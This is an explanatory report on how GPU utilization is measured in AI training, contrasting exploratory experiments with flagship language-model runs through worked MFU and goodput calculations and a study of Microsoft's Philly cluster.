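# GPU utilization in exploratory AI research and in flagship training runs

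## What counts as using a GPU: the measures and the two kinds of work

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip, first built to draw images, that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. AI developers now train nearly all large models on GPUs or on similar chips such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers link hundreds or thousands of GPUs into a cluster, and a program called the scheduler assigns the GPUs to jobs. On many clusters, a job that gets a GPU keeps the whole chip until the job ends. The usual unit is therefore the GPU-hour, which is one GPU held for one hour, whether or not it computes.

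GPU utilization is a loose term for how much of a GPU or group of GPUs is doing useful work. Operators measure it in at least half a dozen ways, and two of those measures can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same job at the same moment.

### Two kinds of work

An exploratory workload is GPU work that people do to learn something. It includes debugging, small trials, hyperparameter sweeps (repeated runs with different settings), ablations (runs with one component removed), scaling experiments and evaluations. In a hypothetical example, a researcher has changed the design of a language model and needs to know which learning rate (the size of each training step) suits it. She trains a small version at sixteen learning rates, each on one GPU for two hours, then writes down the best rate and deletes the models. The sweep used 32 GPU-hours.

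A flagship run is the final large training run that produces a released model, and the longest take months. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tracked 711 hours of a language-model training run on 6,144 GPUs at the chipmaker NVIDIA. That comes to about 4.4 million GPU-hours, enough for about 136,000 of the sweeps described above.

Tuning is worth more on larger runs. One percent more speed on the NVIDIA run would save about 44,000 GPU-hours, which justifies a good deal of an engineer's time. The same improvement on the sweep would save about twenty minutes of GPU time. Even doubling the sweep's speed would save only sixteen GPU-hours, and the researcher may never run that code again. Developers therefore tune their flagship runs closely, and they often publish how efficient those runs were. They seldom publish comparable figures for experiments,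 which take most of their research computing. Experiments could therefore leave a large amount of GPU capacity unused without it showing in the published figures. Whether they do depends heavily on how use is measured.

### From available hardware to useful arithmetic

The loosest measure is a count of working GPUs, which overstates what a large job can get. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's TPU clusters, gives the example of a training job that needs thousands of chips in one connected block. If the free chips are scattered across several data centers, the job may never start. Engineers use the term fragmentation for free chips that no waiting job can use.

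The allocation rate, which Google's engineers call occupancy, is the share of available GPU-hours that the scheduler has assigned to some job. It doesn't measure what happens after a job gets its chips. The rate can stay high while a job waits for data from storage. It can also stay high while the scheduler keeps stopping a job to make room for others (preemption), even though the job loses whatever it computed since it last saved its progress each time. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) notes that a cluster can raise its allocation rate without getting more output from each job.

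People who quote a "GPU utilization" without further explanation usually mean the figure from nvidia-smi, the standard command-line tool for NVIDIA's chips. In this report, "reported GPU utilization" means that figure. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels was executing, over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and a second. A kernel is one program launched on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. A single kernel that runs for the whole sample period therefore gives a reading of 100%, however little of the GPU it uses.

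A data-center GPU contains a hundred or more parallel processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs); NVIDIA's A100 has 108. A small kernel may occupy very few of them. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), from Princeton University, ran a kernel that did nothing but loop for 20 seconds on varying numbers of SMs, and compared the nvidia-smi figure with a reading of how many SMs had work. A kernel on a single SM can show as 100% utilization while the other 107 are idle. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, incorrectly describes the nvidia-smi figure as the share of SMs executing at a given time. By that definition, the kernel on a single SM would have shown about 1% utilization.

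SM activity is the measure that the Uptime Institute's description nearly fits. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation defines it as the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one active warp (a group of 32 threads that execute together), averaged over all the SMs on the chip. A kernel that fills every SM for a fifth of the time scores 20%, and so does one that fills a fifth of the SMs all the time. NVIDIA advises that a value below 50% probably means ineffective use, and that 80% or more is necessary for effective use but does not guarantee it. The reason for the caution is that a warp waiting for data from memory counts as active. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021), a paper on training several small models together, spells out the extreme case: an SM counts as active even in cycles when all of its warps have stalled on memory. (NVIDIA also has a measure by the name of SM occupancy,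 which compares the number of warps on an SM with the maximum it can hold. It has nothing to do with Google's occupancy.)

Modern GPUs do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, special circuits inside each SM that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Pedersen and colleagues note that the tensor cores of one SM on NVIDIA's H100 can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, compared with 256 on 32-bit numbers for its general-purpose units. Tensor-core activity is the fraction of cycles in which these circuits are busy. A stalled program can't inflate it as it does SM activity, but useless arithmetic can. The software cuts each matrix into tiles of fixed size and fills up the last tiles with zeros, which the tensor cores multiply along with the real data. This padding adds a few percent to the arithmetic for large matrices, but it can add more than 50%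 for matrices with sides below 512, which are common in small experiments.

The strictest measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which Google introduced in its report on the PaLM language model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. MFU is the number of operations required for training that the hardware performs per second, divided by the hardware's peak operations per second. It excludes padding, and it excludes recomputation, a common technique in which the GPU calculates intermediate results a second time to avoid storing them. The older hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) includes recomputation, so it can rise without training going any faster.

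MFU has weaknesses too. People have to work out by hand how much arithmetic the model needs, and they get it wrong for new designs. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54.27%, apparently one of the best in the company. The formula left out a step that shrinks the data before most of the computation, and the corrected figure was 18.45%. The peak in the denominator can also change. During the 6,144-GPU run, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of number formats to only 16-bit numbers to debug. MFU rose because the chip's peak is lower for 16-bit numbers, even though the arithmetic done per second stayed about the same.

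Training software commonly computes MFU over the training loop alone, which excludes start-up time. A run that crashes and repeats six hours of work can also show a high MFU in both passes. Wongpanich and colleagues account for this lost time by multiplying three fractions: the share of chip time in which a job has all its chips at once, the share of that time in which it makes progress that it later saves, and the ratio of ideal to actual computing time during that progress. Work lost in a crash lowers the second fraction, but none of these measures reflects whether an experiment was worth running.

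### Measuring arithmetic across a whole fleet

MFU is hard to collect for more than a few jobs because every training program has to calculate and report it. Pedersen and colleagues write that when NVIDIA reviewed a group of its own large clusters, only about a fifth of workloads reported MFU. Training MFU in that review averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% the company considers healthy.

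Their remedy was to read the hardware directly. NVIDIA (2026) presented it to customers on 4 December under the name Tensor Flop Utilization (TFU); the paper, from May, had called it Overall FLOP Utilization. The calculation is one multiplication:

TFU = tensor-core activity × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Clock speed matters because a GPU slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. In one test, an H100 multiplying large matrices continuously averaged 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for the tensor cores. At that speed, even tensor cores that were busy on every cycle would deliver only 74% of the advertised peak.

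Pedersen and colleagues compared TFU with MFU on 608 training jobs that reported MFU. The averages were nearly the same, at 25.0% for TFU and 25.1% for MFU. The two measures agreed less well on individual jobs, with a correlation of 0.53, which rose to 0.78 after the researchers excluded 82 jobs with faulty MFU formulas. TFU and MFU differed by no more than five percentage points for jobs on 768 or more GPUs, but by an average of twelve for the 48 jobs on 16 GPUs. TFU therefore works well for a fleet or a flagship run but is less accurate for small jobs. It also counts padding and recomputation, so it tends to overstate how well small jobs use their GPUs.

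Across the whole fleet, TFU averaged 17.2% for general language-model training, measured over 54.8 million GPU-hours, and reached 30–40% in the best-tuned runs, according to the summary at the top of NVIDIA's post. NVIDIA labels that summary as AI-generated, so the figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the 20% in the paper.

### One hundred GPU-hours, step by step

This table uses invented numbers to follow 100 available GPU-hours on a cluster that runs small experiments. From the fourth row on, the hours in the last column are equivalents, so 24 hours means as much SM time as 24 fully occupied GPU-hours contain.

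| What happens | Measure and its value | GPU-hours left |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs stand ready | hardware available | 100 |
| Jobs hold four-fifths of them | allocation rate: 80% | 80 |
| A kernel runs half of the time | reported GPU utilization: 50% | 40 |
| Kernels fill 60% of the SMs while they run | SM activity: 30% | 24 |
| Tensor cores work a third of that time | tensor-core activity: 10% | 8 |
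| The clock runs at 90% of its maximum | TFU: 9% | 7.2 |
| A ninth of the arithmetic is padding or recomputation | MFU: 8% | 6.4 |

The allocation rate is a share of the 100 hours available, while every percentage below it is a share of the 80 hours allocated to jobs.

A flagship run with an MFU of 40% gets five times as much useful arithmetic from each GPU-hour it holds as these experiments do, even though their reported utilization is 50%. The two percentages measure different things. Tensor cores do nothing while no kernel is running, so the 50% sets only an upper limit on the experiments' correctly calculated MFU. If the kernels in the table had, while running, used the chip as well as a flagship run does, the experiments' MFU would have been 20%. If each kernel had used only one SM, it would have been under 0.5%.

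Headroom, meaning the extra useful computation that existing GPUs could do if people used them better, is smaller than the full gap between 8% and 100%. The clock limit alone rules out 100%, and so does the work that earns no MFU credit. In measurements that NVIDIA cites, matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic in training BERT, an older language model, but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% went to operations that add almost nothing to MFU. The flagship's 40% is a more sensible target, and reaching it would mean five times as much useful computation in the hours that jobs already hold. A scheduler that kept a kernel running all the time would bring the experiments from 8% to 16% without any change to the kernels themselves.

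### Averages over jobs and averages over GPU-hours

A cluster's average GPU utilization depends on whether it is taken over jobs or over GPU-hours. Averaging over jobs gives a ten-second test the same weight as a month of training, while averaging over GPU-hours weights each job by how many GPUs it held and for how long.

Sheinberg and colleagues' records show how much an average over jobs can differ from an average over GPU-hours. Of the 7,399 jobs they logged in ten days, 1,043 lasted less than a minute and never used their GPU. Nearly all of these finished successfully, so they were probably tiny tasks or jobs whose owners had asked for a GPU by mistake. They made up 14.1% of the jobs but only 0.02% of the GPU time. If all the other jobs averaged 30% on some measure of use, these idle jobs would lower the average over jobs to 25.8%, but the average over GPU-hours only to 29.99%. Jobs that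 sat idle for more than eight hours were only 0.6% of the total but held 2.15% of the GPU time, about a hundred times as much as all the short idle jobs together.

The average over GPU-hours is the right measure of unused capacity, since nobody can recover much from jobs that last under a minute. But it can hide poor utilization in experiments when they share a cluster with large training runs. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that served a single language-model project. The great majority of its jobs were small, but a few large ones took most of the GPU time, so the average would mostly reflect those. Measuring how well the experiments used their GPUs would require separating them first and then weighting them by GPU-hours, which few published studies allow.

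### Where the evidence on experiments stands

Small jobs did not do worse on MFU, the strictest measure, in the sample of 608 NVIDIA jobs. Six jobs on 8 GPUs had an average MFU of 28.7%. The 52 jobs on 64 GPUs averaged 23.6%, the 49 on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35.0%, and the nine largest, on 5,888 GPUs, averaged 13.6%. These figures count against a simple rule that small jobs are wasteful, but all of the jobs came from one research group, ran on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's own highly tuned training software, and reported their MFU. Debugging sessions and home-made training scripts usually don't report MFU, and workloads without an MFU figure accounted for about 80% of GPU-hours in NVIDIA's wider review.

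Some of what goes unrecorded is plain error. A robotics group at NVIDIA was training an experimental model on 256 GPUs when the new measure came out lower than expected. Somebody had left a debugging option on in the shared code, and it sent extra checks through the slower CPUs every time the GPUs exchanged data. Turning it off raised tensor-core use 2.5-fold. Pedersen and colleagues remark that teams do not usually invest in tuning smaller experiments, and nobody had calculated an MFU that would have exposed the mistake.

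Most public data on research clusters comes from coarser measures than MFU. Sheinberg and colleagues compared their work with six earlier monitoring studies, five of which did not measure how much of the chip a running program used. Anyone comparing such a cluster with a flagship run's MFU has to estimate the missing measurements.

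## Flagship runs: the efficiency that developers publish

Since 2022, developers of large language models have published model FLOPs utilization (MFU) figures for their biggest runs. For training on thousands of chips, most of these figures lie between about 20% and 55%. Even runs at the top of this range left almost half of the hardware's peak throughput unused. Small differences in the calculation can move a figure by a few percentage points, and changing which peak throughput the calculation uses can halve it.

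### Calculating MFU for a real run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense transformer, the standard design of the early 2020s, every token passes through all of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each parameter costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction. It costs about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. This gives

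MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU)

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gives all the numbers that the formula needs. ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 1.984 million tokens per second on 12,288 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, each with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second).

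- Arithmetic required: 6 × 175 billion × 1.984 million = 2.083 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Hardware peak: 12,288 × 312 trillion = 3.834 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- MFU: 2.083 ÷ 3.834 = 54.3%

ByteDance's published figure is 55.2%. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same text. The computation for attention depends on the length of the text, so 6 × parameters doesn't include it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, adds 12 × layers × width × sequence length to the operations per token. ByteDance's model had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and it trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the extra term adds 2.8%. However, a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which halves the necessary work. Counting half of the term gives 55.1%.

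The 55.2% comes from a speed test of a standard model. ByteDance trained a different, proprietary model in the production run that the same paper describes.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports operations per second for each GPU rather than tokens per second. In one stage of training the 405-billion-parameter model, 16,384 H100s each sustained 400 TFLOP/s. The H100's peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so the MFU was 40.4%, which Meta gives as 41%, presumably because the 400 is rounded. Each token needs 2.43 trillion operations excluding attention, which adds about 8%. Each GPU must therefore have processed 150 to 165 tokens per second, depending on how Meta counted attention. Meta's training budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 67 days at that speed without interruptions.

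### Which parameters, and which peak

Most of the large models in reports from 2025 and 2026 use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) therefore counts 6 × active parameters, those that a given token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its MFU more than eighteenfold.

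Choosing the peak is harder because it depends on the number format. Most training has used BF16, a 16-bit format, but developers now do part of the arithmetic in 8-bit (FP8) or 4-bit (FP4) formats, which the chips process faster. On NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs, the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, but developers often still divide by the BF16 peak. In NVIDIA's benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200 GPUs, switching from BF16 to FP8 made training 22% faster, raising the useful arithmetic from 857 to 1,048 TFLOP/s per GPU. MFU rose from 34% to 42% when measured against a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, but the FP8 run reached only 21% of the FP8 peak, so it was further from the chip's limit than the BF16 run.

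Measuring MFU against the BF16 peak can inflate the figure even more for FP4 runs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) lists "BF16 MFU" figures of 64% to 77% for several FP4 recipes on GB200s, while the same benchmark in BF16 works out at about 44%. On the newer GB300, the FP4 peak is three times the FP8 peak, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), so it is about six times the BF16 peak. A fast enough FP4 run could therefore have a BF16 MFU above 100%. This matters beyond small benchmarks because NVIDIA has trained a model in FP4 on up to 25 trillion tokens.

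Even for a single number format, a GPU's advertised peak can differ from the speed it can reach in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models on H100s and measured 558 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 56% of NVIDIA's stated peak but 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, an estimate of the most an H100 can achieve on matrix multiplication. *LLMQ* (2025) found that NVIDIA's L40S reached only about three-quarters of its advertised peak on one very large matrix multiplication, while the cheap 5060 Ti reached 108% of its own.

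### From about 50% to about 20–40%

The oldest well-known figure, 52% of peak, needs correcting. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) reported it in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. Their formula, reproduced in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), counts eight operations per parameter because the GPUs carried out the prediction step twice to save memory. MFU counts only six, so the comparable figure is about 39%. The 2023 paper also calculates an MFU of 49.5% for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, from a speed of 380 tokens per second on each A100, or 47.5% if attention operations are not counted.

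*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an efficiency of 46% for Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter dense model from 2022 that trained on 6,144 TPUs. ByteDance reported 55.2% in 2024, and Meta later reported 38–43% across the stages of Llama 3's training.

Later figures for mixture-of-experts models are mostly lower. In *MegaScale-MoE*, also from ByteDance, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured 32.5% on 240 NVIDIA H800 GPUs and 27.9% on 1,440. The American company Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main training run had an MFU of 21% when running steadily. Later stages with longer texts had 13.7% and 7.7%, but Reflection's formula leaves out attention, which was only about 2% of the arithmetic in the main run and probably much more with long texts.

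*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. The software reached 30.6% to 40.1% utilization on eight mixture-of-experts configurations. These are the best rates the engineers observed. In these tests, they assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. Runs with a learned router were about 1% slower in the smallest configuration and about 9% slower in the next.

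All the figures in this table use the BF16 peak.

| Source | Model | GPUs | MFU | Useful TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | dense, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 A100-generation | 55.2% | 172 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | dense, 405 billion | 16,384 H100 | 41% | 400 |
| Jin and colleagues | mixture of experts, 352 billion | 1,440 H800 | 27.9% | 276 |
| Tao and colleagues | mixture of experts, 296 billion (15 billion active) | 512 B300 | 34.1% | 768 |
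| *Beam Model Technical Report* | mixture of experts, 501 billion (23 billion active) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | about 470 |

Published MFU has fallen, then, even though each GPU now does far more useful arithmetic than in the ByteDance test of 2024. The trend rests on few cases, and only the Llama 3 and Beam rows describe runs that produced a released model. The other three are speed tests, which tend to flatter. Still, anyone judging experiments on mixture-of-experts models should compare them with something like 20–40%, and 55% would be an unfair standard. (The 11% reported for xAI, which a later section covers, is lower still.)

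### Why large runs do well

Large models multiply large matrices. In Llama 3 405B, some of the matrices measure 16,384 by 53,248, so a single kernel can occupy a whole GPU for a long time, and padding wastes almost no compute. NVIDIA's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of this model's running time. Small models lack this advantage, as a later section explains.

The other advantages come from people having the time to tune. Jiang and colleagues took the standard open-source training software, which had an MFU of 47.7% on 256 GPUs, and improved it step by step to 65.3%:

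- Two changes to the model itself added 5.6 percentage points. One let the two halves of each layer run at the same time, and the other restricted attention to nearby tokens.
- Overlapping communication with computation added 6.2 points.
- Faster kernels for smaller operations added 1.7 points.
- Better data loading and other fixes added 1.1 points.
- Tripling the batch, the amount of text that the model processes between updates, added 3.0 points.

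Overlap matters because the GPUs in a large run exchange results many times in every step, and a GPU waiting for data does no arithmetic. ByteDance's engineers cut matrix multiplications into pieces so that a GPU could exchange data for one piece while computing another. Wongpanich and colleagues write that a similar technique at Google raised throughput by up to 1.38 times and brought a 500-billion-parameter model to 72% of peak on 1,024 TPUs.

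Some of the gains come from a single change. While Reflection was preparing Beam, the kernel for normalization, a minor operation, took up so many SMs that the communication kernels had none to run on. Its engineers replaced that kernel with another version, which shortened each training step by 10% and saved roughly a quarter of a million GPU-hours over the whole run.

A long run also repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times, which makes gradual problems visible. ByteDance's engineers noticed that MFU drifted downward during a run, although the time for the computation itself stayed constant. They found that some code, including Python's memory clean-up, was interrupting different machines at different moments, so all the GPUs had to wait for whichever was furthest behind. Reflection avoids this by running the clean-up on every machine at once, every 50 steps. ByteDance's engineers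 also found that certain machines took about 10% longer than others to do identical work, and removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 points.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one GPU. Engineers often divide its layers into stages on different GPUs and pass small portions of the batch, called micro-batches, from one stage to the next. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the others finish. Meta gives the idle time, as a fraction of the working time, as

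(stages − 1) ÷ (pieces per GPU × micro-batches)

With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, the GPUs would be idle for almost as long as they worked. Engineers can reduce the idle time by giving each GPU several separate pieces of the model. With eight pieces each, it falls to 12% of the working time. More micro-batches would also help, but training becomes less effective if the batch grows too large. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same total batch, each group of GPUs got half as much of it, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

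Mixture-of-experts models have additional overhead. Every token must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. In one of ByteDance's internal models, communication took 32% of training time before the engineers optimized it. The experts are also small, so they multiply smaller matrices. Matrix multiplication takes less than half of DeepSeek-V3's running time, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. Sorting tokens by expert adds about 9% to the time for each layer, even after tuning.

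Overlap can't hide all the communication, because communication and computation kernels compete for the same chip. Tao and colleagues tested a scheme that split each micro-batch in two and computed one half while the other half's data was in transit. It overlapped 72% of the communication time with computation. Perfect overlap would have raised throughput by 15–17%, but the actual gain was 1%. Communication took twice as long as before and matrix multiplications took 20% longer, so Ai2 dropped the scheme from its recipes.

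Memory limits also lower MFU, because they force engineers to use recomputation, and MFU excludes that extra arithmetic. In one controlled test at Ai2, recomputing every layer cut peak memory use by a quarter and throughput by a fifth. Ai2's 1.2-trillion-parameter configuration does not fit in memory without recomputation.

Several of these overheads lower utilization more with each new generation of chips. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on different GPUs and found that MFU was lower on the ones with more computing power, because memory and network links had not sped up as much as arithmetic. On the GB200, the CPUs sometimes can't launch kernels quickly enough to keep the GPU busy.

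### Restarts and goodput

MFU usually covers only the time when a run is active, and large runs stop often. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A single failed GPU can halt all 16,384. Automated recovery handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required substantial work by staff. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. ByteDance also reports over 90% for a production run that lasted several weeks and restarted more than 100 times.

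Engineers call the share of time or capacity that goes into lasting progress goodput. Google's version, ML Productivity Goodput, covers a whole fleet and multiplies the three fractions that the previous section mentioned. Suppose, for example, that a fleet has 100,000 chip-hours available:

- Jobs have all the chips they need at the same time for 95,000 chip-hours. Scheduling goodput is 95%.
- Of those, 85,500 go into progress that the jobs save. The rest go to start-up, waiting for data, and work that a crash destroys. Runtime goodput is 90%.
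- At the chips' theoretical peak, the same computation would have taken 38,475 chip-hours. Program goodput is 45%.

The product is 38.5%. Program goodput resembles MFU, but Google's software calculates the required arithmetic from the model's code before optimization, so nobody has to write a formula by hand. The three fractions affect one another. If engineers speed up the computation, program goodput rises, but start-up and saving take a larger share of the time, so runtime goodput falls. Wongpanich and colleagues do not publish Google's overall result, but they report scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size. Medium-sized jobs do worst because the scheduler prefers to evict them.

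Beam is a rare production run with both MFU and goodput published. Reflection had 6,144 GPUs assigned to it for 21.9 days, but used the cluster for something else for 1.7 of those days. Goodput over the remaining time was 77%, a loss of more than four and a half days. The run restarted 103 times, and the median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step. If every restart had taken that long, restarts would account for only about 17 hours of the loss. Most of the rest must have come from a few much longer stoppages and from repeating unsaved steps.

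Goodput also doesn't account for the slowdown after each restart. Training sped up gradually and typically took 50 minutes to reach 95% of normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had recovered. These slow periods lowered average MFU from 21% to 18%.

Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 13.9%, the share of the hardware's peak that went into the finished model. A separate calculation from the model's size gives the same result. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.34 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 13.9% of the 2.41 × 10²⁵ that 6,144 GPUs could have done at peak in 20.2 days. Multiplying the corresponding percentages for Llama 3 gives at least 37%.

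Reflection's engineers made several fixes before the last fifth of the run, including more suitable alert thresholds, a different schedule for saving progress, and better detection of bad hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so the run made about a quarter more progress per day even though the computation was no more efficient.

MFU and a single run's goodput both leave out GPUs that sit idle between runs or in reserve. Google's scheduling goodput includes them because its denominator is the capacity of the whole fleet. Beam's training job used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. Reflection kept the other eight in each rack, 768 in total, as spares and used them for lower-priority work in the meantime.

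## Microsoft's Philly cluster, 2017: half of the allocated GPU time unused

Philly was the service that Microsoft's teams used to train machine-learning models on shared GPUs. In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) examined 75 days of its records, from October to December 2017. The study was the first large one of its kind and covered 96,260 jobs that hundreds of users ran on thousands of GPUs.

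Each GPU ran one job at a time, and monitoring software logged its reported utilization every minute. GPUs in use averaged 52.3% utilization, so allocated GPUs had no kernel running for nearly half the time. Jobs on 16 GPUs averaged only 40.4%. Jobs held most of the cluster's GPUs, so the cluster would have looked well used to anyone who checked only the allocation rate.

### Why the true figure was lower

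Jeon and colleagues call their utilization figures an upper bound, because Philly's GPUs did not report how many of their SMs a running kernel used. *Datacenter Scale Analysis and Optimization of GPU Machine Learning Workloads* (2021) makes the same point about the 52% figure. The share of SMs that Philly's kernels used is unknown, but if it averaged 60% while they ran, SM activity would have been about 31%.

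GPU use also varied widely between jobs. Microsoft later released part of the data, and Li, Samsi and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Analysis of Production GPU Clusters Monitoring Data via Association Rule Mining*, found that 35% of the jobs in it barely used their GPUs. These jobs tended to be short and to use little CPU time, which suggests that many were debugging runs. Because they were short, they probably account for much less than 35% of the unused GPU time.

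### Placement, neighbors and batch size

GPUs that train one model together have to exchange results at every step. They use fast internal links within a server and the network between servers. Jeon and colleagues suspected that utilization fell when the scheduler spread a job over several servers, and fell further when other jobs on those servers competed for the same links.

They tested this by training ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition model, on two NVIDIA P100 GPUs in four arrangements.

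| Where the two GPUs were | Reported utilization | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Same server | 57.7% | 114.8 |
| Two servers | 49.6% | 98.0 |
| Two servers, with other jobs using the links inside each | 37.5% | 75.6 |
| Two servers, with other jobs using the network between them | 36.5% | 74.1 |

Training speed fell almost exactly in proportion to utilization. In all four arrangements, each percentage point of utilization corresponded to about two images per second. Reported utilization is therefore a good guide to speed when the program and its settings stay the same, but a poor way to compare different programs.

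Placement explains only part of the idle time, since the GPUs were idle 42% of the time even in the best arrangement. Doubling the batch size, the number of images processed in each step, from 32 to 64 raised utilization on one server from 57.7% to 71.1%. That gain of 13 percentage points compares with 8 from keeping both GPUs in one server. Larger batches added little more. A scheduler can't make this change, because the batch size affects how well the model learns and the researcher has to choose it. Jeon and colleagues also mention inefficient code and waiting for data from storage as causes of idle time, but they did not measure either separately. Microsoft researchers later looked for such causes in 400 underused jobs, which a later section covers.

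Slowdowns vary between models, so ResNet-50 does not represent them all. *Gandiva* (Xiao, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) compared several models on Microsoft hardware. VGG16, a larger image model with more data to exchange, ran at 60% of its best speed when its two GPUs were attached to different CPUs in the same server, while ResNet-50 did not slow down. When several jobs competed for the network, ResNet-50 slowed by up to 47%, but the speech model DeepSpeech slowed by only 5%.

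Philly's own 16-GPU jobs show a similar pattern to the ResNet-50 test, averaging 43.7% utilization on two servers, 40.9% on four and 28.6% on eight. A 16-GPU job fills two eight-GPU servers, so no other jobs run there, but on eight servers it shares every machine. The paper also gives an average of 34.3% for two servers, but 43.7% is more plausible because it fits the overall 16-GPU average of 40.4%. These figures are weaker evidence than the ResNet-50 test because the jobs trained different models with different batch sizes.

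Job size alone does not explain the differences either. Jobs on eight GPUs had the highest mean utilization, at 59.0%, compared with 52.4% for single-GPU jobs and 45.2% for four-GPU jobs. But the medians Jeon and colleagues gave in their conference talk fall steadily with size, from 64.7% on one GPU to 44.8% on sixteen.

### Gang scheduling, locality and fragmentation

A scheduler spreads a job over eight servers when it can't find enough free GPUs close together. Training software usually needs all of a job's GPUs from the start, so the scheduler has to assign them at the same time, which is called gang scheduling. Locality is how close together those GPUs are. It is best when they are all in one server, and next best when they are in a few servers on the same fast network.

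Philly's scheduler tried for good locality and then gave up on it by degrees:

1. It reserved suitable GPUs for the job as they became free, for up to two or three minutes.
2. If it still did not have enough, it released them all and tried again two minutes later.
3. After a fixed number of attempts, it accepted GPUs that were further apart.

Fragmentation made the first attempts likely to fail. When jobs were using two-thirds of Philly's GPUs, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty. In a cluster of 100 eight-GPU servers in that state, about 267 GPUs would be free, but at most four servers would be empty. A job that needed five whole servers, or 40 GPUs, could not start.

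Jeon and colleagues separated waits caused by fragmentation from waits caused by a team using up its quota. Fragmentation caused 59% of waits for jobs on two to four GPUs, 74% for five to eight, and 98% for more than eight. It accounted for about 80% of total waiting time. Quota waits were easier to end because the scheduler could preempt jobs from teams that were using more than their share.

Waits were often short. In the queue of one of the largest teams, a quarter of jobs on more than four GPUs and a tenth of single-GPU jobs waited at least ten minutes. Smaller jobs frequently started ahead of larger ones, but in 85% of the cases involving jobs on five or more GPUs, they used idle GPUs without delaying the waiting job.

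Jeon and colleagues argue that Philly's scheduler relaxed its locality requirement too soon for long jobs. Their talk gives a made-up example of a job that would take 24 hours if it started at once on scattered GPUs, but 16 hours if it waited an hour for GPUs closer together. Waiting would finish the job seven hours earlier and, if it used 16 GPUs, save 128 GPU-hours. But a researcher who only wants to check the first half hour of training would gain nothing from the wait. The scheduler therefore needs a rough estimate of how long each job will last. Researchers have used this trace to design many later schedulers, and a later section describes several.

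### Killed jobs and failed jobs

Utilization measures whether a GPU is busy, even if its job never finishes. At Philly, jobs that never finished took about 55% of GPU time.

| How the job ended | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time | Mean reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed | 69.3% | 44.5% | 52.4% |
| Its user killed it | 13.5% | 37.7% | 43.0% |
| It failed, even after retries | 17.2% | 17.8% | 60.4% |

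The failed jobs kept their GPUs busier than the ones that passed, so higher utilization would not have fixed this problem.

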